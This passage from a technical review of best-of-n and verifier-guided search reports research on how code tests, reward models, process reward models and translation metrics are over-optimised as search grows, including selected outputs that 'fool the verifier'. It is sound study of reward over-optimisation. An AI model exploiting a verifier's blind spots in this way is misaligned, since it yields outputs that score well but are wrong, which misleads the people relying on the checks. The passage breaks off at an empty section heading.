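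Iyengar reports a seemingly opposite result. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose with the model's strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues compare the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar compares the share of wrong programs that pass. Both findings can hold because a strong model makes fewer and subtler mistakes. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and the two models' accuracies are 10% and 85%. With Iyengar's false positive rates, 88% of the weak model's passing programs would be correct, and 95% of the strong model's. The false positive rate therefore depends on the generator as well as the test suite, and developers need to measure it again when they change the generator.

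Better tests raise the ceiling. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) added automatically generated tests to a sample of 300 programming problems, and the average false positive rate fell from 8.27% to 2.11%. If those averages applied to every problem and all correct programs passed, the ceiling for a generator with q = 0.1 would rise from 57% to 84%. The new tests also rejected some correct programs on 134 of the 257 problems that received them. The benefit of fewer false positives usually outweighs this loss, because halving f doubles the likelihood ratio, whereas raising t from 0.9 to 1 increases it by only a ninth.

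Current test suites still reject some correct work and accept some incorrect work. An audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in one suite, of which 24 caused it to reject correct work and two caused it to accept incorrect work. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), reviewers examined 216 bug fixes that had passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, and rejected only four.

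Answer checkers in mathematics fail differently, by accepting a correct final answer even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic with manual grading and found that these false positives persisted at every number of samples, as one would expect when the checker doesn't assess the reasoning.

### Mistakes that the generator and verifier share

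Developers often have a language model write the tests, and that model may misread the task in the same way as the generator. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted one misleading sentence into programming tasks, such as a false statement that the input lists were sorted, without changing what a correct program had to do. Both the generator and the model writing the tests saw the sentence. In one case, the selected program assumed that every number after the first even number in a list was also even. A correct program was among the 64 candidates, but the generated tests contained no list that would have exposed the selected program's mistake.

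On HumanEval+, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the misleading sentence lowered the accuracy of the selected programs from 82.1% to 77.0%. He and colleagues then tried several repairs. Adding more tests from the same verifier gained one percentage point, and a separate check designed not to rely on the false premise gained 4.7 points. Drawing more candidates gained nothing, because the false premise had raised the verifier's false positive rate for the errors that the generator tended to make.

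LLM judges can share mistakes too. Iyengar had eight judges assess answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Replacing a single call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers, but also from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The likelihood ratio fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79, and the extra calls brought no useful gain. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same vote lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

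### When more attempts do harm

The ceiling argument treats a wrong output as no worse than none. In practice a program with a hidden bug may cost its user far more than a missing program. Suppose that a correct output is worth 1, an accepted error costs c, and a failure to return anything is worth 0. The expected payoff on a single prompt is then

(a − c·b)/(a+b) × (1 − (1−a−b)^R)

The first factor does not depend on R, so on any one prompt extra attempts either always help or always hurt, depending on whether the odds a/b exceed c. For the generator with q = 0.1, those odds are 1 to 2, so even the first attempt has negative expected value if c is more than half the value of a correct output.

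When prompts differ in difficulty, there can be a best number of attempts. Suppose half the prompts have q = 0.5 and half have q = 0.1, with the same verifier as before and c = 1. The average payoff is 0.130 with one attempt, peaks at 0.187 with three, and falls to 0.152 with unlimited attempts. The search usually ends early on the easier prompts because an output is accepted, so later attempts go mostly to the hard prompts, where an accepted output is probably wrong.

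Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern on HumanEval. They drew 200 programs per task, gave each correct result a value of 1, and tried penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 for accepting a wrong one. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even with no penalty for computation. At high enough penalties, the best limit was zero attempts. The decline was much slower for some model families than for others, and they could not explain why.

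More candidates can also lower accuracy if the user returns the one with the highest score instead of the first one accepted. Suppose that, for the earlier generator with q = 0.5, the verifier gives a top mark to 1% of all correct outputs and 5% of all wrong ones, while its overall acceptance rates stay at 0.9 for correct outputs and 0.2 for wrong ones. Returning the first accepted output still gives an accuracy of 0.82. Returning the highest-rated of n candidates, with ties broken at random, gives 0.75 with four candidates, 0.59 with 16 and 0.26 with 64. As n grows, accuracy approaches 1/6, because the returned output almost always has a top mark and five out of six top marks go to wrong outputs.

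Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out when this happens. A numerical score becomes a yes-or-no verifier once the user sets a threshold, and a stricter threshold lowers both t and f. Plotting t against f for every threshold gives the verifier's ROC curve. Together with q, this curve determines the accuracy of both retrying and best-of-n. If the curve is concave, meaning that the ratio of correct to wrong outputs never drops as scores rise, adding candidates never lowers accuracy. The top mark in the example above breaks that condition.

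Dorner and colleagues also prove that retrying with an ever stricter threshold and best-of-n with ever more candidates approach the same accuracy. This limit depends on the curve's slope at its strictest end, which is the likelihood ratio among the very highest scores. If the curve is concave, retrying approaches the limit with fewer samples on average. Accuracy at small budgets depends on other parts of the curve, so it does little to predict the limit. When they used two Qwen3 models of different sizes as verifiers on school mathematics problems, the two did equally well with few samples, and the larger one did better only with more.

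Choosing the highest-scoring candidate works better than choosing a random accepted one on some tasks but not on others. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest score gave 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for answers accepted by LLM judges. On GPQA, it gave about 43%, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call per candidate.

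### Retrying as a baseline for image systems

Several recent image systems use a language model to control the generator. This controller may plan the picture, rewrite the prompt, choose among generators, check the result and try again. Developers usually compare such a system with a single image from one generator, so they credit the controller with gains that retrying alone would also have brought.

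Xu and colleagues audited four of these systems against a baseline they call single-tool rejection retry. The baseline uses the strongest generator in each system's pool and leaves the prompt unchanged. A small model that reads images, NVILA-Lite-2B-Verifier, scores each picture by how strongly it favours "yes" over "no" when asked whether the picture fits the prompt. The baseline returns the first picture to score at least 0.8, or the highest-scoring one if none does within four or five attempts.

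OctoT2I sends each prompt to one of five generators. GEMS adds planning, memory and a set of stored skills. D-OPCD builds a library of skills, then trains the generator on what it has learned. GenPilot searches over rewritten prompts. The main test was GenEval, a benchmark of 553 prompts in which an object detector and an image-text model check objects, counts, colours and positions. How well GenEval still matches human judgement is a separate question. The four systems' scores below come from their own papers, and Xu and colleagues measured the retry scores.

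| System | Generator | System's paper: one image → full system | Xu and colleagues: one image → retry | Images drawn per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoT2I | Flow-GRPO | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.939 → 0.962 | 1.26 |
| GEMS | Z-Image-Turbo | 0.77 → 0.86 | 0.746 → 0.827 | 1.99 |
| D-OPCD, without skills | Z-Image-Turbo | 0.782 → 0.835 | 0.746 → 0.827 | 1.99 |
| D-OPCD, with skills and training | Z-Image-Turbo | 0.782 → 0.918 | 0.746 → 0.827 | 1.99 |
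| GenPilot | FLUX.1-schnell | 0.658 → 0.696 | 0.665 → 0.818 | 2.30 |

Retrying matched OctoT2I's accuracy and beat GenPilot by 12 points. It raised Z-Image-Turbo's score by 0.081, close to the 0.09 that GEMS gained. This was more than D-OPCD's controller gained without its skills, but less than the complete D-OPCD system gained. OctoT2I needs about 2.5 times less computation than retrying for the same accuracy, since it sends easy prompts to generators that use less computation. These comparisons are approximate, particularly for D-OPCD, whose evaluation used only 194 of the prompts.

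Flow-GRPO was trained with a reward similar to GenEval, which might have made that comparison unrepresentative. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested its base model, SD3.5-Medium, and retrying raised its GenEval score from 0.678 to 0.799. On a second benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, retrying with Flow-GRPO averaged 0.621 against OctoT2I's 0.619. Retrying began from a higher score, however, and its gain was about 60% of OctoT2I's when each was measured from its own paper's starting score.

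### How much the verifier matters

Xu and colleagues repeated the GenEval test with a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as the verifier. On pictures from Z-Image-Turbo, NVILA accepted 90% of the correct ones and 11% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 8.4. Qwen accepted 97% of the correct ones and 54% of the wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.8. Retrying with Qwen reached a score of 0.779, compared with 0.827 for NVILA. A stricter threshold for Qwen, chosen on other prompts, raised its score to 0.803.

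NVILA has an advantage partly because its developers trained it for prompts like GenEval's. Of GEMS's gain of 0.09, Xu and colleagues therefore attribute 0.057 (63%) to selection with a general-purpose verifier and another 0.024 to the specialised verifier, for a total of 90%. That leaves between 0.009 and 0.033 for planning, memory and skills, depending on which verifier makes the fairer comparison.

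The odds formula also shows that the generator still limits the result, because for some prompts it almost never produces a correct picture, which holds down the average accuracy. With Z-Image-Turbo's average accuracy of 0.746 and NVILA's average rates, the formula predicts a ceiling of 0.96, far above the 0.827 that retrying reached. When Xu and colleagues estimated the rates separately for each prompt, the formula matched the measured accuracy to within 0.007 for all four generators, both verifiers and every budget up to the limit. They estimated those rates from the same 39,816 images used for the comparison, so the match confirms the account of how retrying works but does not test the formula's predictions on new images.

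The gains did not make the images less attractive, as measured by automatic scores. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward, which model human preferences and were not used in the selection, stayed the same or rose slightly. Diversity among the four images for each prompt, measured by the distance between their representations in an image model, fell by 1–5%. But these searches used at most five images per result, so they do not show what would happen in a search over hundreds.

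### A gain that selection cannot explain

On GenEval 2, retrying explains much less. Each of its 800 prompts combines three to ten requirements, and a model that reads images scores how well a picture meets them. Z-Image-Turbo scored 30.4 with one image and 34.6 with retrying. NVILA rarely accepted a picture for these long prompts, so the search used an average of 4.7 of its five attempts.

A better verifier would not have closed the gap to GEMS, which reported 63.5. Xu and colleagues let the benchmark's own evaluator pick the best of the five images for each prompt, which gives the highest score that any selection among those images could reach. That score was 48.7, almost 15 points below GEMS, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval was still 12 points below. They could not run GEMS themselves, so different settings may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from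 planning and prompt rewriting. Both can raise q by making a correct image more likely.

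## Text experiments that track true quality as search grows

To detect over-optimisation, experimenters have to measure true quality at many values of n. This is easiest in mathematics, where they can compare each selected answer with the correct one.

### School mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, reported an early decline in true quality as search grew. They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems, and trained verifiers for it. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a GPT-3 model, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second GPT-3 model to predict the mark. On test problems, the verifier ranked new solutions, and the top-ranked one was used as the answer.

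With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the number of solutions ranked by the verifier grew to about 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They settled on 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit. Taking a vote among several top-ranked solutions raised accuracy further. The best number to include in the vote was three to five with 100 solutions, and about 30 with 3,200.

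With some more recent verifiers, true quality does not decline as search grows. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses, using four reward models as verifiers. On GSM8K with OASST, the smallest of the four, accuracy first rose and then fell. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from a single response to best-of-8,192, with Phi-3-Mini as the generator.

| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
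|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The losses on GSM8K and MMLU are the same size, but only the GSM8K loss is clear, because the uncertainty is about 1 point on GSM8K and 5.5 points on MMLU. A positive entry means only that heavy search beat no search. Accuracy may have been higher at a smaller n, as it was in the experiment with the laundry problem.

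### A reward model in place of people

Most requests to a language model have no answer key, which is why Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured quality with a gold reward model. Their design has four steps:

1. Choose a strong reward model, the gold model, and treat its score as true quality.
2. Have the generator write pairs of responses to the same prompts, and have the gold model label the better response in each pair.
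3. Train weaker reward models, the proxies, on these labels. The proxies learn which response won but never see the gold scores.
4. For new prompts, have the generator write a large pool of responses. A proxy acts as the verifier and picks the best of n, and the gold model scores the one it picked.

A single pool of N responses is enough to calculate the average gold score of best-of-n for every n up to N. The responses are ranked by the proxy from worst to best. Best-of-n selects the response in place j from a random subset of size n if the subset contains that response and n−1 of the j−1 responses below it. This happens with probability C(j−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average for each n is the sum of the gold scores weighted by these probabilities.

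Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters, proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion, and a generator with 1.2 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept a tenth for testing. They found that the gain in gold score over a single response follows

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain first rises in proportion to d, with slope α, and then the β term bends the curve downwards. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), and returns to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and its predictions held up when they tested it with n up to 60,000.

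Because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the decline is slow. Suppose that a proxy's gain peaks at 100 candidates. The formula then gives:

| Candidates (n) | d | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 86% |
| 100 | 1.90 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 74% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 56% |

The gain would fall to zero only at about 5 million candidates. If the formula holds, a developer who draws ten times too many candidates wastes a lot of computation but loses only 8% of the gain.

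Gold scores peaked higher with larger proxies, which also had smaller values of β. Both constants changed smoothly with proxy size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for proxies of different sizes. More training data also raised the gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Training four times instead of once on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the proxies' prediction error only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), while training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

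The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and so at almost the same n, whether the generator had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters. The larger generator gave better responses before selection and gained less from it.

### How the peak depends on the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for one using newer and larger models. Their gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The generator, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 training prompts, which were paired to give 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons by varying the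 number of prompts and keeping 300 comparisons per prompt.

They tested every proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gain in gold score at any n they tried. If M is the number of comparisons, this peak gain closely follows

a + b·√(log M)

where a and b are fitted constants. For ten proxies with 0.6 billion parameters, the formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. A formula with √M in place of √(log M) accounts for 80.3%, and one with M itself for 57.1%. Returns to data therefore diminish quickly. According to the fitted curve, going from 600 to 38,400 comparisons brings 70% of the improvement, and the remaining 260,000 or so comparisons bring only 30%.

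The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. For the smallest proxies, a formula with log M in place of √(log M) explains 99.0% of the variation and fits statistically no worse. The two curves are hard to tell apart between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, because √(log M) departs from a straight line in log M by at most about 4% of its total rise. The square root fits the larger proxies better when the labels are free of noise. Aouad and colleagues also tried noisy labels, for which the gold model chose between responses at random but with a higher chance of preferring the one with the higher score. This reversed about a third of the labels, yet the peak gain still followed much the same curve.

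These results describe the height of the peak but not the n at which it occurs. If a proxy's gold score was still rising at 8,192 candidates, its score there would be recorded as the peak.

### The argument for a joint law

Aouad and colleagues also explain why the gain should depend on both the data and the KL divergence. In their model, every possible response has a true quality drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons and a KL budget, K, which caps the KL divergence. Selection can then raise average quality by at most

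σ·√( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The limit from K holds however much data there is. The generator chooses responses without regard to quality, so the quality of a single response follows the bell curve. A standard inequality restricts how much an average can change when a distribution moves by K. Here it implies that, for any positive number t,

t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which gives the tightest limit, leaves a gain of at most σ·√(2K).

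The limit from the data follows from counting the compared responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about any others, whose expected quality stays at the average. So no method can do better than always picking the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are suitable, and the expected value of the best of m draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by at most σ·√(2 log m). The 1 in the formula covers the case where no compared response is suitable.

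Aouad and colleagues then construct a case that comes close to this limit. If the M comparisons cover every pair among √(2M) responses, they give a full ranking. Choosing from that ranking gains about σ·√( 2·min{ K, log(p√(2M)) } ), which for large M is within a factor of √2 of the limit.

The limit stops rising once K passes about log(pM), so they recommend increasing K in step with log(pM). For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so the number of candidates should grow in proportion to pM. In the constructed case, however, the gain stops growing when n is in proportion to p√M. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the two versions give about 800,000 and 2,100 candidates. Because these results are so far apart and p is unknown in practice, the recommendation doesn't give developers a value of n to use.

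The theory also predicts a plateau rather than a decline. In the constructed case, the verifier scores each response by its expected true quality given the comparisons. A larger search budget then only adds responses to choose from, so average quality cannot fall. When real proxies make outputs worse, their scores must differ from expected true quality, for example by being too high for unusual responses. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute most of the decline they saw to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

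### Mistakes in the gold score

The gold model only approximates what people want. Gao and colleagues list the responses that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Candidates (n) | Selected response | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
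| 3,000 to 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model correctly penalises the tornado, but it scores the pothole above the sponge, which is the answer to the riddle. The largest search gave the best result by gold score, but a person would say that the search found the right answer with ten candidates and lost it as the search grew.

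One riddle is weak evidence about averages, but such mistakes can also be systematic. The proxies learn from the gold model's labels, so they can pick up its biases. If the gold model overrates long responses, a proxy will learn to overrate them too. Searching with that proxy would select ever longer responses, and the gold score would rise even as the responses became less useful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may make similar mistakes, and that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Aouad and colleagues took the gold model and the proxies from different model families, which should reduce the mistakes they share, but the proxies still learned from the gold model's labels.

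For this reason, a falling gold score is better evidence than a rising one. A gold score could also fall because the gold model underrates unusual but good responses. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because accuracy on mathematics problems also falls under heavy search. Human ratings are a more direct check, and researchers have used them mostly in machine translation.

### Search that scores every step

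Best-of-n uses the verifier once for each finished response. In step-level search, the verifier also scores unfinished solutions, and these scores decide which ones the generator continues. A process reward model is a reward model that scores individual steps in this way. The usual method is beam search, which Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared with best-of-n on competition mathematics. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, their version works as follows:

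1. The generator writes 16 versions of the first step.
2. The process reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best four.
3. The generator writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 partial solutions again.
4. The search repeats the scoring and continuing until the solutions are complete, and then chooses among the final answers.

A ten-step solution requires 160 scores instead of 16, and the search never returns to a path it has dropped. If each round had a 2% chance of dropping every path that could still lead to the right answer, the search would lose all of them within 20 rounds a third of the time.

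Snell and colleagues tested budgets of up to 256 solutions. Beam search was clearly better than best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse. They sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the generator could solve them unaided. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, but best-of-n did not. Beam search stayed ahead on the third and fourth levels, and neither method made much progress on the hardest. Beam search selected some solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little content and others that were only one or two steps long.

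Snell and colleagues also tried letting the generator write up to three more steps before the verifier scored a partial solution. This should make the scores more accurate, but for the same total computation it generally did worse than the other methods. They think that stronger searches exploit the verifier's mistakes more, though the computation used for the extra steps probably also contributed.

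Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, traced failures to particular steps. They also compared beam search with repeated sampling by how often at least one finished solution was correct. Beam search was ahead with a single finished solution, by more than 20 points in some settings. In the settings they describe, repeated sampling overtook it at between 4 and 16 solutions and led by between 5 and 30 points at 32 solutions.

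In most of these comparisons, beam search still improved, but more slowly. However, when Yu, Li and Wang kept the number of finished solutions at eight and generated more candidates at each step, results did not improve and sometimes got worse. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches they examined, the verifier had at some point dropped every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

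Yu, Li and Wang found that beam search fell furthest behind repeated sampling on hard problems, whereas Snell and colleagues found that it helped most on fairly hard ones. Their different measures may explain this apparent conflict. Yu, Li and Wang's measure gives credit for a correct solution without requiring the method to pick it out from the wrong ones, which favours repeated sampling. Snell and colleagues scored one chosen answer for each method.

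Best-of-N sampling and beam search can perform about equally well when a search has to return a single answer. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a Qwen mathematics model and its process reward model on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% and the better of two versions of beam search averaged 71.9%. The difference was not statistically significant, even though beam search generated considerably more text. A greedy search that kept only the best partial solution did not benefit from more candidates per step, scoring 71.6% with six and 71.2% with 20.

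Cinquin and colleagues found that the scores were least reliable in the earlier steps of a solution, where step-level search depends on them most. The correlation between the score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier.

### When a wider beam helps

Whether a wider search is worthwhile can depend on the quality of the scores. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran the same beam search with two scores. One was perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the model that wrote it and needs no extra training. The other came from a process reward model. The search chose among up to 16 candidates at each step at width 4 and did no selection at width 1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects.

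| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

With perplexity as the verifier, accuracy was flat for Qwen and fell for the other two generators. The declines are uncertain, since Llama's accuracy at beam width 4 has a standard error of 3.4 points. With the process reward model, all three generators did best at width 4. Dalal and colleagues did not test wider beams, so it is unclear where accuracy would stop rising.

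They also derive a limit on the useful number of candidates. Suppose that one candidate is correct and the other n−1 are wrong, that the correct one is better by Δ, and that the verifier adds Gaussian error with standard deviation σ to every score. The luckiest wrong candidate gains about σ·√(2 log(n−1)) from error, which exceeds Δ once n is greater than

1 + exp( Δ²/(2σ²) )

Search does not necessarily do harm beyond this point, although Dalal and colleagues say it is expected to. If Δ is twice σ, the limit is about 8 candidates. With 9, the verifier still picks the correct one 69% of the time, compared with 11% for a random choice. The formula also assumes that a pool of any size contains only one correct candidate, whereas larger pools usually contain more. It is more useful for showing that a small improvement in the verifier can justify a much larger pool.

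*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B lost accuracy sharply once the beam size exceeded two. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B levelled off or declined.

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse how such a search fails. A search that keeps only one partial solution can fail when a single hopeless candidate happens to outscore every promising one, whereas a search that keeps four fails only when four hopeless candidates do so in the same round. A wider beam therefore gives some protection if the number of candidates per round stays the same. In the experiments of Dalal and colleagues, however, that number grew with the square of the beam width, which also gave more wrong candidates a chance of a lucky score.

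*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a version of beam search that chooses among partial solutions using the generator's own probabilities, estimated from sampled continuations, and applies the reward model only to complete responses. The paper proves that beam search has an advantage over best-of-n in this setting.

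## Machine translation and the test against human ratings

Machine translation offers the most direct evidence on whether people like the outputs a search selects. The verifiers are comparatively good because researchers have trained translation metrics on large collections of human ratings. Researchers also regularly pay professionals to assess the selected translations. Professional ratings are closer to true quality than a gold reward model's scores, although raters disagree with one another.

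### Two ways to search with a metric

A quality estimation (QE) model, such as CometKiwi, takes a source text and a candidate translation and gives the candidate a score. QE decoding is best-of-n with such a model as the verifier. Many other metrics also need a human reference translation for comparison, which doesn't exist for a new sentence. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets around this by using the generator's own candidates in place of references. The method has a long history in speech recognition and older translation systems. As Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, set it out, the score of a candidate h is

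score(h) = (1/|S|) · Σ u(h, s), summed over every s in S

where u is the metric and S is a set of generated translations, usually the candidates themselves. The search returns the candidate with the highest average similarity to the others.

Suppose a generator produces three English versions of "Der Hund schläft auf dem Sofa" (the dog is sleeping on the sofa). A simple metric for comparing two versions is twice the number of words they share, divided by their combined length in words. Leaving out each version's comparison with itself doesn't affect the order.

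| Candidate | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The dog is sleeping on the sofa | – | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| B: The dog is sleeping on the couch | 0.86 | – | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| C: The dog sleeps under the sofa | 0.62 | 0.46 | – | 0.54 |

Candidate A wins. C scores low partly because of a real mistake ("under") and partly because of a harmless difference ("sleeps"). B loses to A only because C contains "sofa". A learned metric would probably treat "sofa" and "couch" as nearly the same. But if most candidates put the dog under the sofa, no metric would help, because the mistake would be the consensus.

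MBR decoding also takes more computation than QE decoding. With 128 candidates, QE decoding needs 128 scores, while MBR needs up to 16,256, one for each ordered pair. As the pool grows, a candidate's average similarity approaches its expected similarity to the generator's output. Choosing the candidate with the highest average then favours candidates the metric overrates, just as best-of-n does.

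### Professional ratings of metric-selected translations

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested both methods. They drew 128 translations of each sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, used many metrics in turn to select one, and scored each selection with all the metrics. They compared these selections with greedy decoding, in which the generator takes the most probable next word each time. Professional annotators then marked the errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs. In this kind of annotation, a formula turns the marked errors into a score, commonly with five penalty points for a major error and one for a minor error.

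MetricX is a neural metric that predicts an error score, so lower is better. When Kovacs and colleagues used it to select translations, its score fell from 1.58 to 0.656, a drop of 58%. Related neural metrics also improved, but chrF, which counts the character sequences a translation shares with a human reference, worsened from 57.2 to 50.3.

A lower chrF score does not necessarily mean a worse translation, because a good translation may use different words from the reference. The human ratings were therefore decisive, and they showed that selecting translations with any single metric gave no gain over greedy decoding. The neural metrics had overrated the selected translations, even those selected with a different neural metric.

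This is strong evidence of score inflation, but it doesn't establish over-optimisation. A greedy translation is often better than a single random sample, so selection may have improved on random samples but only matched greedy decoding.

An ensemble of metrics beat greedy decoding in the human ratings. Kovacs and colleagues had each metric rank the candidates and selected the one with the best average rank. If one metric ranks a candidate first and another ranks it 60th, its average rank is 30.5, so it loses to a candidate that both metrics rank tenth. Averaging ranks therefore protects against mistakes peculiar to one metric, but not against mistakes that all the metrics share. It also works when the metrics use different scales.

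The study's negative result has two limitations. Only one person rated each translation, so a small gain from a single metric could have gone unnoticed, and all the translations came from one generator.

### When a different metric is not an independent one

A common precaution is to select outputs with one metric and evaluate them with another. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues argue in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (2025) that this often fails in translation because most metrics have similar architectures and were trained on similar data. They ran MBR decoding with 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2-7B, a language model built for translation. The table gives some of their results for English to Chinese. COMET and BLEURT are neural metrics that compare a translation with a reference.

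| Selected with | chrF (higher is better) | COMET (higher is better) | BLEURT (higher is better) | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.2 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 1.40 |
| chrF | 43.5 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 1.42 |
| COMET | 39.8 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.9 | 87.1 | 74.3 | 1.29 |

Each metric gives its highest score to the translations selected with it. Selecting with COMET improves the MetricX score but slightly lowers the BLEURT score. That disagreement was unusual, since every pair of neural metrics agreed on the other three language directions. Agreement between metrics is weak evidence of better translations if the metrics make the same mistakes.

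The earlier Gaussian example, in which quality and the verifier's error both have a standard deviation of 1, can show how large the effect is. Add an evaluator whose score is the same quality plus an error of its own, which has the same standard deviation and is also independent of quality. If the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the evaluator's expected score for outputs with a verifier score of s is

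(1 + ρ) · s/2

As before, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 candidates raises the verifier's score by 2.50 and quality by 1.25. The score from an evaluator whose errors are independent of the verifier's also rises by 1.25 on average, which matches the gain in quality. If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.5, the evaluator's score rises by 1.88, which overstates the gain by half.

The correlation between two metrics' scores doesn't determine how much of their error they share. Pombal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT on individual translations. The example with ρ = 0.5 produces the same correlation. Two more accurate metrics with independent errors would also produce it if the variance in quality were three times the variance of each metric's error. Telling these cases apart requires human ratings.

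Pombal and colleagues compared COMET with human scores for English to Chinese translations from the 2024 WMT competition. They measured the lead of a Tower model, which had used COMET for minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, over four other systems in both COMET and human scores. They did the same for GPT-4, which the human raters scored highest for this language pair. For the same lead in human score, Tower's lead in COMET was larger than GPT-4's.

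The distortion did not affect every sentence. When Pombal and colleagues compared COMET-selected translations with greedy ones from the smaller Tower model, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change in about 63% of cases. In roughly another third, COMET rose while chrF fell. An average over the whole test set does not show this split.

### Why earlier studies found that people preferred the selected translations

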